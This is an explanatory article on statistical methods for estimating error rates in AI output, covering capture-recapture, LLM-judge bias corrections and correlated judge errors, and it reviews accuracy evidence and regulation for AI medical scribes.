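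### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Two people who check the same items independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, is best known from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch are already marked.

Suppose two editors each read the same 400 summaries. The first finds 12 bad ones, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first editor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first editor catches 60% of the bad summaries. If 12 is 60% of the total, there are 20 bad summaries. In general, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each editor found and *m* is the number both found.

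With small numbers it is better to use Chapman's version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Here that is 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.

| | Second editor found it | Second editor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First editor found it | 6 | 6 |
| First editor missed it | 4 | about 3 (estimated) |

The first editor alone would have reported an error rate of 3%. The two lists together contain 16 bad summaries, or 4%, and the estimated total of 19 puts the rate at nearly 5%. The standard uncertainty formula gives this estimate a typical error of about three summaries, so the total could easily be 16 or 25.

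Software engineers have used this method since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions of software requirements and designs, treating the defects each inspector found as one capture. Nobody knew the true number of defects in those documents, so the researchers couldn't check how accurate the estimates were.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes both editors have the same chance of finding every error, or at least that one editor's misses are unrelated to the other's. Some errors are harder to see. Suppose there are 40 bad summaries, 20 easy to spot and 20 hard, and each editor catches 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each will find about 18, with 13 in common, so the formula will give a total of 25. It has missed 15 of the 40, nearly all of them hard. If both editors read only the summaries, the estimate also leaves out any omission that neither could have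 noticed. The result is best treated as a minimum.

False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If two of the second editor's ten findings turn out not to be errors, the estimate falls from 19 to 16. Before calculating the estimate, the editors therefore need to check the original document and agree on whether each finding that only one of them made is an error.

Double marking takes twice the time, but the second editor doesn't have to read everything. If they read a random quarter of the sample, the overlap between the summaries each editor flags gives a rough estimate of the first editor's sensitivity. The estimate is very rough when errors are rare, because both editors may have flagged only one or two of the same summaries. Planting errors is more practical when the work is good, and capture-recapture suits work with many errors.

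### Checking against the source

A reviewer who doesn't check the source can find only errors that look wrong. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked work containing planted errors, which were plausible but wrong figures, such as a number from the wrong period or another company. The reviewer caught none of them with no lookups in the source data, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment didn't test people, but a person would also have to look up a revenue figure to recognise that it was last year's.

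When a reader doesn't have time to check every line, the choice of lines matters. With a single lookup, the AI reviewer found the incorrect figure about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random. So some errors do look slightly odd, but the reviewer still missed two thirds of the errors.

An editor who checks each statement in a summary against the source can still miss omissions, because every statement can be correct while an important fact is missing. The editor also has to check the source against the summary. They can read the original first, list its decisions, deadlines and sums of money, and then look for each one in the summary. This gives them specific items to check instead of the vague question of whether anything is missing.

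The best evidence for this approach comes from AI reviewers of medical notes. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and check the note for each one, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. The best of their ordinary scored designs flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Even with the list, the model missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. Physicians don't share the AI's particular weakness with omissions, so they could gain less from this approach.

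### Marking before seeing the AI's answer

To keep people from relying too much on the AI's answer, Shi and colleagues suggest hiding it until people have reached their own, but they didn't test this. They also cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

People who commit to an answer first can still be persuaded by an AI that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. An assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time when nobody told them it was wrong. One that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, so they showed no sign of being able to tell the two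 apart. When participants got feedback after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time.

That was a severe test, because the assistant argued its case for up to five minutes, which a summary can't do, and the questions were so hard that people in a trial run got fewer than half of them right. An editor who has the original document has a much firmer basis for disagreeing with the AI. But the experiment is still a reason to write down the first judgement and keep it, so that any later change towards the AI's answer is visible and has to be justified from the source.

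The method is easiest when the AI's answer is short, such as a category or a yes or no. The reviewer can then mark the item from the source without seeing the AI's answer, and a spreadsheet can compare the two. A second person who doesn't know which answer came from the AI settles any disagreement. For a summary, the list of facts from the original partly serves the same purpose, provided the editor finishes it before opening the summary.

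## Using a second AI as checker

An *AI judge*, a language model that marks another model's output right or wrong, can mark all 2,000 of the editor's summaries while people mark a small sample. The judge will miss some errors, as human reviewers do, and flag some summaries that are fine. The share it flags can therefore differ from the true error rate, and the editor can use the human marks to estimate by how much.

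### Why the judge's own count is biased

Suppose the judge catches 80% of wrong summaries and has a *false alarm rate* of 5%, meaning it flags 5% of the correct ones. If 40 of the 2,000 summaries are wrong, it flags 32 of those and 98 of the 1,960 correct ones. It therefore flags 130 summaries, or 6.5% of the batch, although only 2% are wrong. Only about one in four flagged summaries is wrong, because the batch contains so many more correct summaries than wrong ones.

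| True error rate | Share the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This judge estimates the error rate correctly only when 20% of the work is wrong. Its estimate is too high below 20%, because false alarms outnumber missed errors, and too low above 20%.

Judging more items doesn't remove the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that caught 70% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct items. With 1,000 items judged, the usual 95% interval around the raw result almost never contained the true value, except at the few error rates where missed errors and false alarms roughly cancel out.

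### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Let *e* be the true error rate, *S* the judge's sensitivity, *F* its false alarm rate and *f* the share of items it flags. The flags are either caught errors or false alarms, so

*f* = *S* × *e* + *F* × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*f* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

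For the editor's judge, that is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. (Anyone who looks up the recent papers should know that several of them, including the one by Lee and colleagues, define sensitivity the other way round, as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts.)

In practice the editor doesn't know *S* and *F*, and has to estimate them from items that people have marked. Suppose people mark a random 200 of the summaries:

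| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked it wrong | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| People marked it right | 11 | 184 | 195 |

The judge's estimated sensitivity is 4 out of 5, or 80%, and its estimated false alarm rate is 11 out of 195, or 5.6%. With 6.5% of the batch flagged, the corrected error rate is 1.2%. This estimate is fragile, because two more false alarms in the sample would have made it negative.

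The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows where the trouble comes from:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *e*)² × *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*ᵣ + *e*² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*ᵥᵥ] ÷ (*S* − *F*)²

Here *N* is the number of items the judge marked, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ᵥᵥ are the numbers of items that people marked right and wrong. Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty is in the second term, which comes from the false alarm rate. Dividing by (*S* − *F*)² increases the variance more when the judge is poor at telling right from wrong. If a judge catches 60% of errors and flags 40% of correct work, *S* − *F* is only 0.2, which multiplies the variance by 25.

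### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or false alarm rate. It takes the judge's rate for the whole batch and adds the average difference between the human and AI marks on the items that have both:

error rate = judge's rate on the batch + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

In the editor's sample, people marked 2.5% of items as wrong and the judge flagged 7.5%, so the judge's rate was 5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 5 points from the judge's 6.5% for the batch gives an estimated error rate of 1.5%.

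This gives the judge's marks full weight, even if they're poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a tuned version that gives a weak judge less influence. For right-or-wrong marks, the best tuning amounts to finding the share of flagged and of passed summaries that were really wrong in the sample, then applying each share to the same group in the whole batch. In the sample, 4 of the 15 flagged summaries were really wrong, and so was 1 of the 185 that the judge passed. The batch has 130 flagged and 1,870 passed summaries, so the estimate is 130 × 4/15 + 1,870 × 1/185, or about 45 wrong summaries. This is the same weighting as in stratified sampling, with the judge's verdicts defining the strata.

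| Method | Estimate from this sample | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 2.5% | 1.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.2% | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.5% | 1.6 points |
| Tuned version | 2.2% | 0.9 points |

The typical errors assume a true rate of 2%, the judge described above and a very large batch. Two of the three corrections are less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge.

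### Which correction to use

If the human-marked items are a random sample of the batch, the tuned version is the best choice. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it is at least as precise as plain prediction-powered inference, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods with mediocre judges on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, using 10% of the human votes for the correction. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the plain one and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

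Rogan–Gladen is preferable when the human-marked items come from a different source and have a different error rate. Suppose the editor uses an archive of marked summaries with a 10% error rate to correct the judge's 6.5% on the new batch. If the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate are the same on both, Rogan–Gladen will still give 2% on average. Plain prediction-powered inference will give 4%, and the tuned version 6.3%, because both assume that the archive resembles the batch. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased in simulations where the batch was always 50% correct and the marked set was anywhere from 25% to 75% correct.

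That advantage depends on the judge being as accurate on the new work as on the archive. If the errors in the archive are mostly blatant, the judge's sensitivity will look too high and the corrected error rate will come out too low. A fresh random sample avoids that assumption, so it's worth the trouble if people can mark one.

### When a judge saves human work

With the tuned correction, 200 human marks plus the editor's judge are about as informative as 244 human marks alone. That saves 44 checks, or about seven hours. If 30% of the summaries were wrong, 200 human marks plus the same judge would be as informative as about 490 alone. Judges help least when the work is good, because false alarms then outnumber the few real errors.

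The saving is also limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the AI it judges, no correction can reduce the human marks needed by more than half. This limit seems to apply to the editor's judge, which is right about 95% of the time, while the AI that writes the summaries is right 98% of the time.

The requirements for Rogan–Gladen are stricter still. Lee and colleagues work out when it beats spending the same human effort on a plain random sample, assuming that AI judging is free and unlimited. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be right more than 85% of the time if half the work is wrong, 93% if a tenth is wrong, and 98% if 2% is wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers,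 was good enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, one judge of the same kind was good enough.

Choi and colleagues ran the largest test of this. Each of eight AI models judged the other seven's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, making 56 pairs. On the text-only benchmark, MMLU-Pro, using a judge took fewer human marks than direct random checking in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images, it did so in none. The comparison favored the judges because it assumed the best possible mix of right and wrong answers for measuring the judge and did not count the work of finding those answers.

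The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which cut the human marks needed by about 31%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but using it would have taken four times as many human marks as leaving it out. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap between its sensitivity and its false alarm rate.

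Judges also cost money to run. For the six pairs that saved human marks, the break-even cost of a human mark was about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. Above that cost, the saving exceeded the judge's fees. An editor who earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes per summary costs $5 a mark, so using the judge would save money for five of the six pairs.

These results are for Rogan–Gladen, and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference would probably have done better. With enough human marks, it shouldn't do worse than using the human marks alone, since it can give a useless judge a weight near zero. But that weight is uncertain when there are few marks, so the editor can't count on a gain from a small sample.

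### Borrowing another model's correction

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every AI it judges can give badly wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two judges marked the answers, and the study corrected both models' results with the same set of error rates.

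| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate marks | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw marks already ranked the wrong model ahead, and the borrowed correction made the error two or three times larger. The corrected 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so the result would have looked conclusive. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, the gap between sensitivity and false alarm rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing.

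Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then so wide that they were of little use. The tuned method picked the right model but estimated its lead at about three times its true size. With a judge this weak, it makes sense to have people mark more answers.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's two error rates and the gap between them, with intervals, for every model in a comparison. A clear difference between the models' gaps is a reason not to use the same correction for all of them, but a shared correction can mislead even when no clear difference appears. On maths questions, where the gaps didn't clearly differ and the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still showed Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points.

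### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. Because a judge marks a mistake it shares as correct, models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

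Both corrections can handle this as long as people mark the actual output of the AI in question. Planted errors are a riskier way to measure an AI judge's sensitivity, because they may not be mistakes the judge itself is prone to.

Judges tend to be wrong about the same items, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The design effect applies here as it does to summaries that share a source, so *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

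| Judges | Correlation between their errors | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges built from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 independent judges |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge set-ups for product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The first two rows are from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the third from Kohli and the last from *SynthAVE* (2026). The three leading models in the second row come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing another kind of system may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and ordinary language models also tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

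Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one statement followed from another, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been over 99.9%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. This ambiguity may exaggerate the number of shared errors here, but it can't explain the shared errors in tasks with clearer answers.

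The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. Kohli's panel did no better than the best single judge, while the 21 set-ups in *SynthAVE* together beat each of their members. In that product-data panel, errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a new family added more than a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues got the most independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right less often (91.5%) than that of the three leading models (93.3%). An editor with a few hundred human marks can test whether the panel beats its best member on the job at hand.

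Any panel's votes on one summary are not independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers using 100 questions and ten judges. In up to 28% of trials, counting all 1,000 votes as independent produced a "significant" difference that disappeared in a proper test.

### Pooling what several judges find

Several judges are more useful for finding errors than for voting on them. A majority vote dismisses an error that only one judge notices, but people will see that error if they review everything that any judge flags.

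Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

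All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the authors' statements about pre-registration and reporting all their measures, and no system flagged that results might have been left out. For summaries, a list of facts from the original document can help a judge catch some omissions, as it did with the medical notes.

Pooling also produces more false alarms, but Litvak didn't measure how many. Together, the systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates or about genuine flaws in the originals, and somebody would have to sort through them. The planted errors may also differ from natural ones, since Litvak made them harder after the models caught nearly all of the first set. Litvak also relied on an AI, with some spot checks, to decide which comments matched which errors. The 71% therefore can't be used to predict how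 many errors a judge would catch in the editor's summaries.

### What the judge is told about the AI's record

A judge's instructions can change its sensitivity. Lijo's AI reviewer let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the briefs when Lijo told it that the drafter's error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. On average, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it checked none of them.

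The reviewer was still as good at recognising errors. It corrected every wrong figure when it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, and missed only errors it hadn't looked for. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble later.

In another set of trials, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this helped little. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. The experiment tested only one model, whose instructions put a price on each check, so other reviewers may react differently. But an editor who wants every summary checked can leave the drafter's track record out of the reviewer's instructions, require the reviewer to check each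 statement against the original, and look at the log to see whether it did.

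## Accuracy standards in medicine

Medicine has no single accuracy standard. A laboratory measuring blood sugar, a clerk entering trial data and a company selling a cancer test work to different limits, and only some of those limits are law. Health services in the US and UK mostly rely on doctors to review AI-written consultation notes instead of setting a numerical accuracy standard.

### Numerical limits for different tasks

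The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require US laboratories to regularly test samples sent by an outside body and get results close enough to the target value. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, pays for blood tests that screen for colorectal cancer only if they meet minimum accuracy standards. The standards for entering trial data, assigning billing codes and typing up dictation are mostly conventions. The last row of the table comes from a simulation by Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*.

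| Task | Limit | Who set it, and when | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring blood glucose in a laboratory | At least 80% of test samples within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is larger | CLIA rules, current limits since January 2025 | Yes, for US laboratories |
| Screening blood for colorectal cancer | Detects at least 74% of cancers and clears at least 90% of people without one | Medicare, January 2021 | Yes, if Medicare is to pay |
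| Entering clinical-trial data | 50 wrong fields in 10,000 (0.5%) | Data managers' convention, no single date | No, custom |
| Medical coding | 95% of codes right | Employers' convention, no single date | No, custom |
| Transcribing dictation | About 98% accuracy, often with serious errors counting for more | Trade convention, no single date | No, custom |
| AI advice to novice nurses on complex tasks | 89% of advice right | Tajima, 2026 | No, a model's output |

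The percentages aren't comparable because they count different items. On average, a record with 20 codes has one error at 95% accuracy, while a patient file with 1,000 fields has five errors at 99.5% accuracy.

Tajima calls the nursing thresholds illustrative, so they are not a standard. Tajima calculated a nurse's error rate as the chance of following the AI's advice multiplied by the chance that the advice is wrong. In the model, a novice facing a complex task follows the advice about 94% of the time, so the advice has to be right 89.4% of the time to keep the nurse's error rate below 10%. The data on how far people rely on AI came from laypeople predicting the results of speed dates, and the main version of the model assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right.

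### Why a diagnostic test needs two rates

Medicare sets separate limits for a cancer test's sensitivity and *specificity* because a missed cancer and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Sensitivity here is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose 10,000 people have a screening test and 50 of them have cancer. This table compares a useless test that never flags anybody with one that only just meets Medicare's minimums:

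| | Flags nobody | Just meets the minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 0 | 37 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 13 |
| People without cancer flagged | 0 | 995 |
| Overall error rate | 0.5% | 10.1% |

By overall error rate, the useless test is 20 times better. To compare them sensibly, we have to decide how bad each kind of error is. If a missed cancer does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *A*, the average harm per person is

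*d* × (1 − sensitivity) × *M* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − specificity) × *A*

where *d* is the share of people who have the disease. The real test finds 37 more cancers at the price of 995 false alarms, so it does less harm if missing a cancer is at least 27 times as bad as sending a healthy person for an unnecessary colonoscopy.

The same reasoning applies to a single patient. If an AI puts the chance of disease at *p*, flagging the patient is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI should flag anybody with more than a 1% chance of disease. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a hospital needs to know both rates at the threshold it will use.

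A clinical note also needs two rates, but specificity doesn't apply directly because nobody can count everything a patient didn't say. A checker can instead measure the share of important facts that the note omits and the share of its statements that have no support. A scribe that writes down everything will do well on the first measure, but the doctor may struggle to find the important facts.

### The pilot at UC Davis

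The University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%. They looked for four kinds of error and rated each from 0, a negligible risk, to 5, a risk of serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it.

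| Type of error | Notes with it | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something said, but recorded wrongly) | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |
| At least one of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more likely to be serious. One draft wrongly told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

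The published figure of 94.7% of notes free of significant errors counts only errors rated 4 or 5 as significant. Errors rated 3 included a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction to raise a dose when the treatment plan said otherwise. Counting errors rated 3 as significant raises the total from 23 to 59. The 32% figure excludes notes whose only errors were rated 0, such as a record of advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

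### How the physicians chose and marked the notes

The 356 notes were not a random sample. If they had been, the Wilson interval for serious errors would run from 3.4% to 8.2%, or between about 260 and 620 of the 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to evaluate ten drafts a day for two days, enough to cover most of each day's clinic. This was a reasonable way to stop physicians from picking interesting cases, but most evaluated fewer than 20 drafts, and the median was 11.

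The team received 57% of the 620 evaluations it had asked for. If the drafts without evaluations had contained no serious errors, the rate across all 620 would be 3.1%. If serious errors had been twice as common in those drafts as in the evaluated ones, the rate would be 7.6%. Busy physicians might have skipped the drafts that needed the most repair, or reported only those, so we can't tell whether the missing evaluations made the observed rate too low or too high.

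The physicians were also volunteers, and each used the scribe for between 10 and 809 notes. A heavy user could have little more weight in the results than someone who rarely used it. The notes are also clustered, with about a dozen per physician. If a tenth of the variation came from differences between physicians, the 356 notes would provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 2.8% and 9.8%.

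Each physician evaluated notes of their own visits, which helped because they had been in the room and knew what had happened, including things nobody said aloud. But they were working from memory, which makes omissions especially easy to overlook. Half of the evaluations took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after.

Different physicians also seem to have had very different standards. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 of their notes a perfect score. The chance of this would have been about one in 60,000 if they had found problems as often as their colleagues did. Yet in another set of 21 notes, specialists in the same field changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice. They may have been rewriting for style, or fixing errors they didn't think were worth reporting.

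*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) found many more errors using scripted visits. Medical residents and researchers read 11 scripts, based on real consultations, aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 69% of these errors, compared with 45% at UC Davis. We would expect this difference if physicians working from memory miss omissions, but the products, patients and definitions also differed. Fox and colleagues' count of about one note in three is close to the UC Davis figure, but it used yet another definition.

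Self-marking may not make the total too low. Physicians in the UC Davis survey reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included, so some "omissions" may be personal preferences. For serious errors, though, an underestimate seems more likely than an overestimate. A second clinician could test this by marking a random 100 of the same notes against the recordings, without seeing the first set of marks. Taylor and colleagues suggest a similar check using several reviewers and transcripts.

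Clinicians often rate the notes themselves in these pilots. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) analysed clinicians' ratings of 494 notes out of more than 25,600 in Hawaii. The clinicians gave 86.6% of the rated notes one of the top two scores for accuracy and 4.7% one of the bottom two. These are satisfaction scores, and a note with one dangerous error could still get four out of five.

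### Fifty emergency discharge drafts

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested an AI that drafts discharge notes from written hospital records. An audit of 50 drafts at a Seoul hospital found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied.

| Error | Drafts | 95% interval (Wilson) |
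|---|---|---|
| Omission | 6 of 50 (12%) | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| Invention | 1 of 50 (2%) | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Either, if all seven were in different drafts | 7 of 50 (14%) | 7.0% to 26.2% |

One invention in 50 cases gives the same wide interval as the editor's one bad summary in 50. Song and colleagues also describe their cases as carefully selected. They chose 20 with no specialist consultation, 20 with one and 10 with several, so the rates may not hold for the whole department.

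The study is more useful for showing how six emergency physicians edited the 50 drafts. Five removed the invented splint, and the least experienced left it in. The six had already written their own notes on these cases without the AI, and in 21 of 36 chances they had left out the same items as the AI. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items probably weren't critical to safety. That is plausible, but doctors can also leave out something important, so their agreement with the AI doesn't prove that the items were safe to omit.

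### AI notes compared with human notes

Whether AI notes are worse than human ones depends on the humans and the conditions. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standardised primary care cases to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored the notes out of 50. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for acute back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes 20.3. The AI notes scored furthest below the human ones on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

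In Seoul, raters scored the AI's unedited drafts at 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.20 for notes that physicians wrote by themselves. Drafts that the physicians had edited got 4.38, so editing seems to have lowered the score slightly. However, the raters agreed poorly about correctness, and the differences disappeared when the team used only each rater's first 50 cases.

The two results needn't conflict. The Seoul system had been trained on that hospital's own discharge notes, and the physicians it was compared with typically spent 70 seconds on each note. Reddy's team tested commercial products on recorded speech. Five cases are also a very small sample, regardless of the number of raters. Both studies compared quality scores, so neither gives a human baseline for dangerous errors.

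### What regulators and health services require

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to ensure that users approve every output before acting on it, and to run ongoing audits of clinical documentation. Organisations should also collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But they have to define their own measures of accuracy, and the sections on monitoring give no maximum error rate or sample size. NHS England's 2026 letter to hospital boards, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, repeats that users are responsible for reviewing and validating the output.

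MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, does not class a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes unreviewed and orders tests by itself. Even a simple one becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. No regulator therefore tests an ordinary scribe's accuracy before a hospital starts using it, which leaves a doctor reading the note as the main safeguard.

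Doctors have objected to this decision. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) is concerned about responsibility falling on individual clinicians and hospital trusts, and about similar products facing different rules because their makers market them differently. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics say the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

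The rules may change, as the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published recommendations on 10 September 2026 that include continuous monitoring of AI in real use, according to the radiologists' professional body (RCR, 2026). The government's response was to follow later (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has also begun looking into AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*.

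The clearest national requirement in the US is that a physician or other practitioner must sign records that AI has transcribed. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* describes this requirement as part of a July 2025 update. Medicare can refuse to pay if the signature is missing. An earlier version of the guidance, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements*, describes a signature as a sign of knowledge, approval, acceptance or obligation. A signature shows who is responsible for the note, but not whether that person read it closely.

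Testing by health institutions is less settled. Biro wrote in January 2025 that US health facilities had to test AI scribes themselves because there was no standard way to evaluate them. *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, points to new standards from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The guidance they published in September 2025 is voluntary and includes monitoring AI tools after they come into use.

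| | Clinician's review of every note | Sampling by the institution |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Expected before anyone relies on the note | Ongoing audits expected, with no set size or error limit |
| MHRA | Part of the reason an ordinary scribe isn't a device | Outside the guidance for products that aren't devices |
| US Medicare | Signature required | Not part of the signature rule |

### Why notes need both review and sampling

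A clinician's review can correct a note before it harms the patient. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a month and 5% contain a serious error. Without review, 500 bad notes go into patients' records. If clinicians fix 60% of them, 200 remain. If the hospital then checks a random sample of 200 signed notes, it will find only about four of the remaining bad ones.

From the sample, the hospital can estimate that about 2% of its signed notes are still seriously wrong, with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. Individual clinicians can't know this, because they don't see the errors they miss. If they catch only a third of serious errors, which was roughly the best result in the experiment with AI-drafted replies, about 330 seriously wrong notes remain, and each clinician may still feel that the review is working.

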